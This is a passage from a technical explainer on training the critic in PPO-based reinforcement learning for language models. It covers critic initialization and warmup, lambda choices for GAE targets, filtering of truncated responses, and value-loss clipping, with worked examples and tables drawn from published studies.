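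When value clipping is on, verl and NeMo RL compute the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with a version held close to the old one, and use the larger. The result is never smaller than the plain mean squared error. In the *Quickstart* log, the loss of 18.472 corresponds to a mean squared error of at most 36.9, or a typical error of up to about 6, on a task where every reward is 0 or 1.

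For any other library, including OpenRLHF, a one-token test shows whether the value loss includes the factor of one half. If the old and new predictions are both 1 and the return is 0, clipping has no effect. The loss is then 0.5 if the code includes the factor and 1 if it uses the plain squared error.

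## Initializing and warming up the critic

The worst critic readings so far, T1's explained variance of −33.6 and the value loss of 18.472 in verl's example log, come from the start of training, when the critic has barely trained on the policy's returns. These early errors enter the advantages and affect the first policy updates. Developers can reduce them by choosing better initial weights for the critic and by training it for a while before the policy starts to change.

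### Three places to start

A reward model already has the two parts a critic needs, a language model and an output layer that gives one number, and early RLHF work initialized the critic as a copy of it. Stiennon and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2020 for summarization, and OpenAI did it again for InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues kept the method when they later rebuilt the summarization work. Citing earlier research, they write that it can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce the policy's drift. They didn't compare it with another starting point, but it did not prevent learning. A GPT judge preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

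A second option is to copy the supervised policy and replace its next-token output with a new scalar layer. This needs no reward model, which suits training with a verifier, but the new layer's random weights give arbitrary predictions. T1's critic with the EV of −33.6 started similarly, from the pretrained model that also supplied the policy. Setting the new layer's weights to zero would avoid a very negative initial EV, because the critic would then predict the same constant for every prefix, which gives an EV of 0.

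The third option is to start from a critic trained in an earlier run. It has already learned to predict returns from unfinished responses, though for a different policy and perhaps for different prompts and rewards. T1's production run used such a critic.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared ways of preparing the critic for PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model and a learned reward model. One critic began as a copy of the reward model, and another as a copy of the supervised model with a random output layer. The two runs differed early in training but converged to similar results. In another run, the critic trained alone until its value loss was close to zero before PPO began. This made training steadier, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a general practice. They compared the runs by their training curves, without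 human ratings of the resulting models, so they could have missed a modest difference in quality.

Their stopping point, a loss near zero, is also questionable because return noise keeps even a perfect critic's loss above zero on new responses. A loss that low suggests either that the rewards hardly varied or that the critic had memorized them.

### Why a reward model gives unfinished responses low values

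Initializing the critic from the reward model did no lasting harm in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where it ruins training. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math with $\lambda=0.95$, no KL penalty, and a verifier that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as PPO started, validation scores fell and responses became much shorter. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it probably wasn't what pushed the responses to be shorter. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic, which had started as a copy of a reward model.

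The mismatch comes from how developers train the two models. A reward model's training loss uses only its output at the end marker. The network also produces a number at every earlier token, but the loss doesn't constrain those numbers. A critic needs those earlier numbers to be accurate, because it must predict how a response will turn out before the policy has finished it.

The earlier outputs tend to be low, although in principle they could be anything. Yuan and colleagues think this is because an unfinished response looks like a bad one, and looks worse the more of it is missing. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the end marker were almost always negative for all their reward models and policies. In one example they print, a summary ending with "leave me alone?" scores 0.65. After the first few tokens, its outputs lie between about −4.5 and −7, then rise steeply at the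 end. The next table shows the advantages its last four tokens would receive if the critic were an exact copy of this reward model, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Token | Value before it | $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | 0.70 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| alone | −3.93 | 2.10 | 4.58 | 4.44 |
| ? | −1.83 | 2.07 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| end marker | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

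The critic's value rises as the summary nears completion, so every $\delta_t$ is positive, whether or not the token improved the summary. GAE sums these TD errors backward from the end, so more of them count toward the advantages of earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues plotted the same pattern in their math runs, where earlier tokens had more positive advantages.

### From positive advantages to shorter responses

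Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favor early tokens and therefore writes less, but this conclusion needs more explanation. The bias that shortens responses comes from the critic's predictions after a token, which enter that token's advantage estimate when $\lambda$ is below 1. A value that is too low before the token is only a baseline error.

Suppose the policy is partway through a math problem. If it answers now, it will be right half the time, for an average reward of 0. If it reasons for another 200 tokens, it will be right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4. The critic predicts −0.8 for every prefix that is still reasoning and 0 once the answer has begun. At $\lambda=0.95$, the token that begins the answer gets an average advantage of 0.8, because the critic's prediction rises by that much at that token. For a token that continues the reasoning, the same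 rise comes 200 tokens later and is weighted by $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, so the token's average advantage is practically zero. The policy therefore learns to answer now, even though it would do better to keep reasoning. At $\lambda=1$, the two average advantages would be 0.8 and 1.2, and the policy would learn to continue.

The critic keeps training and would eventually correct its early values, but by then the policy may have almost stopped generating long solutions, so it has few chances to learn that they earn more reward. This is probably why an error confined to the first part of training can lower the final score.

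It also suggests why the reward-model start worked for summarization. Huang and colleagues' summaries were short, so the final score still had some weight at the first token, and their KL penalty discouraged large changes to the policy. Yuan and colleagues had no such penalty, and their responses could run to thousands of tokens.

### What value pretraining adds

Yuan and colleagues addressed the problem by training the critic on responses from a fixed policy before PPO, a step they call value pretraining. After this step, the responses no longer collapsed. They combined it with separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic, and tested the combination on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with contexts of up to 8,000 tokens.

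| Method | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with value pretraining, one $\lambda$ for both networks | 29.4 |
| PPO with value pretraining and separate $\lambda$ | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

The table has no row for separate $\lambda$ without value pretraining, and the gain from 5.6 to 29.4 may not come from pretraining alone. The run that scored 29.4 has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run elsewhere in the paper where the policy's $\lambda$ was 1, while ordinary PPO used 0.95, so some of the gain could come from the higher $\lambda$.

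*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, isolates the effect better because it makes seven changes to PPO and then removes them one at a time. It again used a 32-billion-parameter model and a math verifier. The full recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Removing value pretraining lowered the score to 11, the largest drop of the seven. The next largest drop, to 33, came from removing the separate $\lambda$. Ordinary PPO scored 5. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO, giving drastically shorter responses and answering without reasoning.

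Three repeats of the full recipe all reached 60 or 61, so chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap. But the baseline critic started as an untouched copy of a reward model, which is an especially bad start for long reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much pretraining would help a critic that started from the supervised policy or with a zero output layer. The two papers also share several researchers, a model family and a type of task, so they don't independently confirm the result for chat models with learned rewards. For those models, the main evidence is the steadier training curves reported by Zheng and colleagues.

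### A warmup procedure

Critic warmup and value pretraining follow the same steps. The procedure below adds a held-out check to the one that Yuan and colleagues describe.

1. Freeze the policy and sample responses to the training prompts. Set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Train the critic to predict, at every token, the return that the finished response earned. With a frozen policy the true values don't change, so this is ordinary regression.
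3. At regular intervals, measure the critic's error and EV on the held-out prompts.
4. When these stop improving, save the critic.
5. Load the saved critic and start updating the policy. The critic continues to train alongside it.

The saved critic can serve many runs that start from the same policy, so developers pay for a long pretraining only once.

Held-out prompts matter because a large critic can memorize which training prompts tend to earn high rewards. Sampling several responses per held-out prompt also gives an estimate of the highest attainable EV. Comparing average predictions with average returns separately for early and late tokens is useful too, because the errors of a critic initialized from the reward model depend strongly on token position.

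Yuan and colleagues advise training the critic until value loss and explained variance both reach "sufficiently low values", and *VAPO* repeats the phrase. Value loss should be low, but explained variance should be as close to its ceiling as possible, because a high value indicates a good fit. A developer who took the advice literally would stop training with a useless critic.

The loss curve can also mislead. In Yuan and colleagues' pretraining run, the loss fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. They interpret the fast part as the critic finding the right range, and the slow part as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely. The slow part is easy to miss. In the earlier example, the success rate is 90% on half the prompts and 10% on the other half. A critic that starts by predicting −5 everywhere has a loss of 30.5. Once it has learned to predict the average return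 of 0.5, the loss is 0.25, but EV is still 0 because the critic can't yet tell an easy prompt from a hard one. Learning that difference lowers the loss only to 0.09, but raises EV to 0.64. On a chart that starts at 30.5, this last drop in loss would be barely visible, so the critic would appear to have finished learning before it could tell the prompts apart.

### T1's reused critic

Yang and colleagues' first training run for terminal tasks used a new critic with no warmup. Explained variance (EV) started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In their production run, which used a warmed-up critic, EV never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

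Unlike in the procedure above, their warmup trained the policy along with the critic. Both networks trained for one epoch on about 14,600 tasks with a pass/fail reward, and the team then kept only the critic. The production run loaded the critic's weights without the optimizer state, and recalibrating the critic took just two rounds of rollouts.

However, the two EV curves do not isolate the effect of warmup. The production run used different tasks, rewarded the number of passed tests instead of a pass or fail, and started from a fine-tuned policy instead of the base model. It also used a method that makes the trainer activate the same parts of the network as the sampler did. The change of reward alone could have raised EV, since the number of passed tests is partly predictable from the task. The production curve may also show the first run's critic at a later stage, since Yang and colleagues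 call that trained critic the run's lasting contribution.

T1 shows that a critic can be worth keeping after a change of tasks, reward and policy. The rewards in the two runs had different scales and meanings, but both depended on whether an agent's commands were accomplishing the task. A critic trained on one reward could plausibly have learned features of the terminal session that also predict the other. Two rounds of recalibration might be too few after a larger change, such as from coding to open-ended chat.

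### How long to warm up

Yuan and colleagues made the only direct comparison of warmup lengths. They started PPO from critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps. After 100 steps of PPO, they tested the models on benchmarks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Codeforces (a programming contest site).

| Test | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
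| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

They recommend 100 steps and suggest that the critic may overfit after that. The evidence that 50 steps were too few is fairly good, since that model did worst on all four measures. The evidence against 150 steps is weaker, because it rests on a five-point drop on one measure while the other three are level or slightly better. Measuring the three critics' value loss on held-out data would have tested the overfitting explanation directly.

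Other teams have chosen quite different lengths.

| Study | Task and reward | Warmup before policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chat, learned reward model | Until value loss is near zero |
| *VAPO* | Math, verifier | 50 steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | Coding, math and search, automatic scoring | 30 steps |
| Yang and colleagues | Terminal tasks, automatic tests | One pass over 14,601 tasks, then two rounds |
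| Qi and colleagues | Math with a verifier, open-ended prompts with an AI judge | 15 iterations |

Pan used 200 steps on two small puzzle games. None of these numbers is a good default, because the amount of data per step varies widely. At the batch size of the main run, the 50 steps in the *VAPO* recipe come to about 410,000 responses. That is 13 to 27 times as many as in Zhou and colleagues' 30 steps, which come to about 15,000 responses on coding and math, or 31,000 on search. The number of distinct prompts also matters. Zhou and colleagues' coding runs had so few problems that the critic trained on each one two or three times before the policy changed.

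Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report no benefit from warming up the critic, but give no figures. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, training both the policy and the critic from the first iteration.

Three features of this test make the result less surprising. The basic recipe used $\lambda=1$, so a bad critic added noise to the first policy gradients but did not bias them toward early endings. The critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's. Each run also lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or more than a thousand responses per problem, which left plenty of time to recover from a poor start. Qi and colleagues still used a 15-iteration warmup for every critic in their larger experiments, one of which had about 40,000 problems. Their result is a reason to doubt that every run needs a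 warmup, but it does not justify skipping one in long-response training with $\lambda$ below 1.

A warmup does not protect the rest of the run either. In Zhou and colleagues' coding experiments, all the runs had the same 30-step warmup, but reward later collapsed repeatedly under ordinary PPO. Training was steadier when responses cut off at the length limit were excluded from the policy's updates but kept in the critic's, though reward still dropped sharply near step 160. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to noisy returns in the critic's updates, which better initial weights would not remove.

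### When the policy moves on

Warmup teaches the critic the values of the frozen policy, and those values start to change with the first policy update.

The critic in the earlier example correctly predicts 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones. If training raises the success rates to 95% and 60% but the critic does not change, its predictions become 0.05 too low on the easy prompts and 0.5 too low on the hard ones. Its EV falls from 0.64 to −0.11, so subtracting its predictions leaves the advantages with more variance than subtracting a constant would. Even a perfect critic for the new policy would have an EV of only 0.18, because the two groups' success rates are now closer together. Most of the fall from 0.64 would therefore have happened anyway, but the drop below zero is due to the outdated predictions.

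The policy also begins to write prefixes that were rare during warmup. Over T1's production run, the average attempt grew from about 10 tool-call turns to 21. A critic trained mostly on short attempts would have had little training data for the fifteenth turn of a long one.

In RLHF with a KL penalty, the returns also change after warmup. During warmup the frozen policy is normally identical to the reference model, so the log-ratio is zero at every token and the return is just the reward model's score. Once the policy moves, the return includes a penalty. With $\beta=0.05$ and log-ratios that sum to 10 over the response, the return at the first token is 0.5 below the score, while the return at the last token is almost equal to it. Warmup doesn't train the critic to predict this difference, however well the critic fits the scores.

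Extra warmup has diminishing value because it refines the critic's predictions for a policy that training will soon replace. Warmup only needs to make the critic accurate enough for the first updates. After that, the critic must learn fast enough to keep up with the policy, which is why the *VAPO* recipe sets the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's.

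## Choosing what the critic is trained to predict

After warmup, the critic keeps learning from each new batch, and every update needs a target for every prefix. A Monte Carlo target is the return the rollout earned. A bootstrapped target replaces part of that return with the critic's earlier predictions for later prefixes. Many runs bootstrap only because one setting, $\lambda$, controls both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, and it commonly defaults to 0.95.

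### How old predictions enter the target

Libraries usually build the target by adding the critic's old prediction back to the advantage, $\hat V_t=\hat A_t+V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$. With $\gamma=1$ and a single final reward $R$, substituting the expanded form of GAE gives

$$\hat V_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+l}).$$

The prediction at $s_t$ cancels, but the predictions for all later prefixes remain. The weights add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the final reward and the old predictions. At $\lambda=1$ the old predictions drop out and the target is $R$ at every position.

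In the Canberra example, the Monte Carlo target is 2.0 for all five tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, the targets are 1.88 at "It", 1.93 at "is" and 1.99 at "Canberra", because the critic's lower predictions pull the earlier targets down.

A Monte Carlo target is right on average, since the true value is by definition the average return, but it is noisy. It also gives every prefix of a response the same number, including the prefixes before and after a fatal mistake. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that prefixes with the same target can still have different true values. The critic can learn the difference by averaging over many responses. If prefixes containing a certain mistake lead to failure nine times out of ten, the prediction that minimizes the squared error is 0.1, even though each response supplies only a 0 or a 1.

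A bootstrapped target has less noise when the old predictions are good, because each prediction stands in for an average over many continuations. If the predictions are wrong, their errors carry over into the target. For example, if every prediction is too high by $b$, the target for a prefix with $n=T-t$ tokens after the next one is too high by $(1-\lambda^n)\,b$.

### How the final reward fades with distance

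The final reward has weight $\lambda^{n}$ in the target, which shrinks quickly in long responses.

| Distance $n$ from the end | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 1 |

At $\lambda=0.95$, the target for a prefix 1,000 tokens from the end of the response is practically the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The critic can learn about the outcome at that distance only indirectly. It first corrects its predictions near the end, and the corrected predictions then enter the targets of somewhat earlier prefixes in the next batch.

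If the critic fitted every target perfectly, each round would carry a correction about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens further back, which is 20 tokens at $\lambda=0.95$ and 100 at $\lambda=0.99$. A correction would need about 50 rounds to travel 1,000 tokens at $\lambda=0.95$, 10 rounds at $\lambda=0.99$ and one round at $\lambda=1$. A neural network may carry corrections back faster by generalizing from late prefixes to early ones, or more slowly because it fits its targets imperfectly. The true values also change during these rounds because the policy is changing.

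Yuan and colleagues give two more reasons to prefer Monte Carlo targets. Bootstrapped targets change whenever the critic changes, which tends to make training unstable, while predicting observed returns is ordinary regression. They also trace the default of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and the totals vary widely. A verifier gives one bounded number per response, so there is less variance to remove.

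### When explained variance compares the critic with itself

Bootstrapping also makes explained variance (EV) a less reliable measure of the critic's accuracy. If a library computes EV against a training target that consists mostly of the critic's own predictions, the critic can have a high EV without predicting any outcomes.

The reversed critic from the earlier table, which predicts 0.1 on easy prompts and 0.9 on hard ones, has an EV of −1.92 and a mean squared error of 0.73 against the observed returns. If it repeats the same prediction at every token of each 10,000-token response, its EV over all tokens against bootstrapped targets with $\lambda=0.99$ is 0.98 and its error is 0.004. With 1,000-token responses, the EV is still 0.72. Both EVs are high because only tokens near the end of a response have targets that depend much on the reward.

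Qi and colleagues observed the same problem in training. They tested on math problems that the model could already solve, so a sound recipe should have brought the reward close to 100%. They had already replaced PPO's clipping with a rule that limits the absolute change in each token's probability, and bounded the critic's predictions to the reward range. With $\lambda=0.99$ for both the policy and the critic, EV against the bootstrapped target rapidly approached one, but policy training stayed unstable.

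They then set the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 and left the policy's at 0.99. Training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025 became steadier, and the run converged faster. EV, which now measured the fit to the observed rewards, fell to what they consider a reasonable level, even though the critic had probably become more useful.

Developers should therefore report both EV and value loss against observed returns, whichever target trains the critic. This takes almost no extra computation, because the rewards are already in memory and the return at each token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. verl computes its logged EV against the training target, so the metric measures fit to observed returns only when the $\lambda$ used to compute that target is 1. If the metrics are computed against the training target, a switch from bootstrapped to Monte Carlo targets will raise the reported loss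 and lower the reported EV even if the critic has improved.

### Separate lambdas for the policy and the critic

Yuan and colleagues introduced decoupled GAE, which runs the GAE formula twice on the same rollouts, with $\lambda_V=1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda_\pi$, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages. They argue that noisy targets harm regression less than noisy advantages harm the policy gradient.

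Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the baseline $V(s_t)$, but when $\lambda_\pi$ is below 1, their formula also contains predictions for later prefixes, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient. Decoupling helps because Monte Carlo targets can make the predictions more accurate.

To find a good setting for the policy, Yuan and colleagues kept $\lambda_V$ at 1 and varied $\lambda_\pi$ in their math runs.

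| Test | $\lambda_\pi=0.9$ | $\lambda_\pi=0.95$ | $\lambda_\pi=0.99$ | $\lambda_\pi=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The run with $\lambda_\pi=1$ did worst on all four measures, and Yuan and colleagues recommend values of at least 0.95 but below 1. These runs all use the same critic target, so they don't show whether Monte Carlo targets are better than bootstrapped ones.

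Their ablation without decoupled GAE, which scored 29.4 on AIME, was meant to test that, but its scores suggest that the shared $\lambda$ was 1. If so, the critic had Monte Carlo targets with and without decoupling, and the 12.5-point drop measures the effect of the policy's $\lambda$.

The ablation in *VAPO* is better evidence. Removing decoupled GAE lowered the score from 60 to 33, and the paper attributes this drop to the decay of the reward signal, which implies that the critic's $\lambda$ was below 1 in that run. Together, this ablation and Qi and colleagues' test make a good case for $\lambda_V=1$ in long math responses scored by a verifier.

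None of these ablations used a learned reward model. In RLHF with short responses, the final reward still has some weight in the first token's target even at $\lambda=0.95$, so the gain from Monte Carlo targets may be smaller.

### Matching lambda to response length

A fixed $\lambda_\pi$ treats short and long responses very differently. At 0.95, the window of a few dozen tokens that dominates each advantage may be half of a short answer but a tiny part of a long solution. Length-adaptive GAE, introduced in *VAPO*, makes this window a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response. The GAE weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, and setting this sum equal to $\alpha L$ for a response of $L$ tokens gives

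$$\lambda_\pi(L)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of a long response, whatever the length. The formula needs $\alpha L>1$, so code must handle very short responses separately.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a lot. *VAPO* uses 0.05, and Qi and colleagues use 0.4. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

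| $\alpha$ | $\lambda_\pi$ at 1,000 tokens | $\lambda_\pi$ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of final reward at first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, early tokens still get almost no direct signal from the final reward, so the policy relies on how the critic's predictions change over roughly the next 5% of the response. This can work if the critic is accurate, which is why Monte Carlo targets and value pretraining matter so much in that recipe. Replacing length-adaptive GAE with a fixed $\lambda_\pi$ lowered the *VAPO* score from 60 to 45.

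### Where a policy lambda of 1 works as well or better

Other experiments favor $\lambda=1$ for the policy too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a model with 16 billion parameters (2.4 billion active per token). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) found $\lambda=1$ more stable than 0.95, with better final performance. Ordinary PPO uses one $\lambda$ for both networks, so raising it to 1 changes both the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. Some or all of the gain could come from the critic's targets.

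Qi and colleagues separated the two by keeping $\lambda_V=1$ and varying only $\lambda_\pi$. The run with $\lambda_\pi=0.99$ fitted the 1,460 training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked early and then declined. With $\lambda_\pi=1$, accuracy did not decline this way, but learning was slower. Length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha=0.4$ learned faster than $\lambda_\pi=1$ and overfitted less than $\lambda_\pi=0.99$, so they adopted it. If the main drawback of $\lambda_\pi=1$ is slower learning, its low scores in Yuan and colleagues' table may be partly due to those runs being too short.

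PPO with $\lambda=1$ can do badly on very small training sets. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it was unstable when trained on four olympiad problems. When trained on four easier problems, it shortened the responses but took many more steps than a run with $\lambda<1$, which needed about 40. The two runs also differed in training data, because the $\lambda<1$ run used eight problems.

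Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues model how closely a batch's gradient points along the true policy gradient. The expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, $c$ is the cosine for the estimator's average gradient, and $\nu$ measures its noise. Bootstrapping usually lowers the noise, but a biased critic also lowers $c$. A larger batch averages out noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$.

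Suppose a heavily bootstrapped estimator has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and a lightly bootstrapped one has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. Heavy bootstrapping is better with 100 rollouts, where the cosines are 0.24 and 0.15, but light bootstrapping is better with 10,000, where they are 0.76 and 0.80.

Wei and colleagues' training runs fit this account. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math with a verifier, keeping $\lambda_V=1$ throughout. PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ was among the most compute-efficient methods at small batch sizes, but GRPO beat it at batch sizes of 1,024 responses or more. PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ or 1.5 tied with GRPO at the largest batch size, 4,096. In their simulated control tasks, where scores ranged from 0 to 1, $\lambda_\pi=1$ scored within 0.004 of $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size. The critics in these experiments received extra information, such as the reference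 answer in math. A critic without this information would probably be less accurate, which would make heavy bootstrapping riskier.

The evidence for $\lambda_V=1$ is more consistent than the evidence for any particular $\lambda_\pi$. For the policy, $\lambda_\pi=1$ is the safer choice when batches are large or the critic predicts observed returns poorly. A lower, length-adaptive $\lambda_\pi$ can speed up learning when rollouts are scarce and the critic is accurate.

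### Which rollouts the critic must see

Even observed returns give the wrong target if the critic trains on a selected set of rollouts. Training systems cut off responses that reach a length limit, and the verifier usually marks them wrong, though some might have reached the right answer with more tokens. Many recipes leave these truncated responses out of the policy update to avoid penalizing unfinished reasoning. With PPO, developers must also decide whether to exclude them from the critic's training.

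Zhou and colleagues derive what happens when both networks skip them. Fix a prompt, treat the whole response $\tau$ as one action, and let $C$ be the event that the response finishes within the limit. A critic that trains only on finished responses learns their average reward, $V_C=\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]$, which is a fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in C}\pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)}{P_\theta(C)},\qquad P_\theta(C)=\sum_{\tau\in C}\pi_\theta(\tau).$$

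Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in C}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P_\theta(C)}-V_C\,\frac{\nabla_\theta P_\theta(C)}{P_\theta(C)} .$$

Since $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(C)=\sum_{\tau\in C}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)$ and $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the two terms combine into

$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V_C)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\big].$$

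The right-hand side is the expected policy gradient when truncated responses are left out of both the policy and critic updates. Training therefore maximizes the average reward of the responses that finish, which can rise even as the policy finishes a smaller share of its responses.

The earlier result that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient depends on the probabilities of all possible responses summing to one. But the probabilities of the finished responses sum to $P_\theta(C)$, which the policy can change, so the baseline now affects the direction of the update.

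If the critic trains on every response, it learns the overall average $V_{\text{all}}=\mathbb{E}[R]$ instead. The policy still skips truncated responses, and its expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V_{\text{all}})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\big]=\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]+(V_C-V_{\text{all}})\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(C).$$

The added term pushes the policy toward finishing whenever finished responses earn more than the overall average.

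Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a short and a long method. The short method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. The long one finishes 30% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases, so its average reward is 0.27. For each method, the next table shows the share of responses that enter the policy update multiplied by their average advantage. The method with the larger product becomes more likely.

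| Truncated responses | Critic's value | Short method | Long method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by both networks | 0.435 | +0.083 | −0.083 |
| Skipped by the policy only | 0.435 | +0.083 | +0.070 |
| Skipped by both networks | 0.669 | −0.035 | +0.035 |

When both networks skip truncated responses, the policy moves toward the long method, although that method earns less than half as much as the other. Policy-only filtering moves the policy in the right direction in this example, but only by a narrow margin. If the long method were right every time it finished, it would still earn only 0.3 overall, but the policy would move toward it because its product would be 0.083, compared with 0.075 for the other method. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that policy-only filtering remains biased, and show that the bias vanishes as truncation becomes rare.

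The derivation assumes an accurate critic, ignores PPO's clipping, and treats the response as a single action. When the critic makes a prediction at each token, the filtered critic still learns the average among finished continuations, but the exact gradient formula may not hold.

The experiments nevertheless show the predicted pattern. Zhou and colleagues' coding runs had a 32,768-token limit. When truncated responses were excluded from both policy and critic training, the reward among finished responses rose, but the truncated share approached 100%, so the overall reward was low. With no filtering, reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding truncated responses only from policy training gave the highest overall reward and the least truncation, apart from the setback near step 160.

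On math problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering both networks led again to more truncation and lower scores. Policy-only filtering at first matched unfiltered PPO but later collapsed. Its best AIME 2024 score was 60.7, against 64.1 for unfiltered PPO. On the coding task, two of three policy-only runs with different critic initializations collapsed. On a search task, both policy-only and unfiltered PPO eventually fell to nearly zero on all seven validation sets.

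These results are strong evidence for keeping truncated responses in the critic's training data, but they don't show whether to leave them out of the policy's training data. A critic with the right target can still learn badly from noisy returns, so Zhou and colleagues also changed each prompt's weight in the critic's loss.

Other filters can distort the critic's target in the same way. For example, a critic trained after dynamic sampling would learn the success rates within the remaining groups instead of the policy's actual success rates. Training the critic on the unfiltered samples avoids this.

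## Clipping value updates

Value clipping discourages the critic from moving a prediction far toward its target on a single batch. It is common in PPO code, usually with a range of 0.2. It often has no effect, and with a learned reward model it can slow the critic's learning.

### The clipped loss, case by case

Let $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ be the prediction recorded before the update, $V_\phi(s_t)$ the current one and $\hat V_t$ the target. The clipped prediction stays within a distance $\epsilon_v$ of the old one:

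$$V_{\text{clip}}(s_t)=V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\mathrm{clip}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_{\text{old}}(s_t),\,-\epsilon_v,\,\epsilon_v\big).$$

The loss uses the larger of two squared errors:

$$L^{\text{clip}}_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big)\Big].$$

Inside the range, the two errors are equal and the critic trains as usual. Outside it, $V_{\text{clip}}$ is constant, so its error has no gradient, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. A token outside the range therefore contributes no gradient to the critic whenever the clipped error is larger. The table shows this for an old prediction of 0, a target of 1 and a range of 0.2.

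| Current prediction | Clipped prediction | Unclipped error² | Clipped error² | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.69 | 1.44 | Pulls up |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Pulls up |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | None |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Pulls down |

The gradient is zero when the prediction is 0.3, which is past the clipping range's upper limit of 0.2 and closer to the target of 1. If the prediction instead falls to −0.3, below the range, the full gradient still moves it back up. A prediction of 1.5 overshoots the target but gets no correction, because it is still closer to the target than 0.2 is, and this remains true until the prediction exceeds 1.8.

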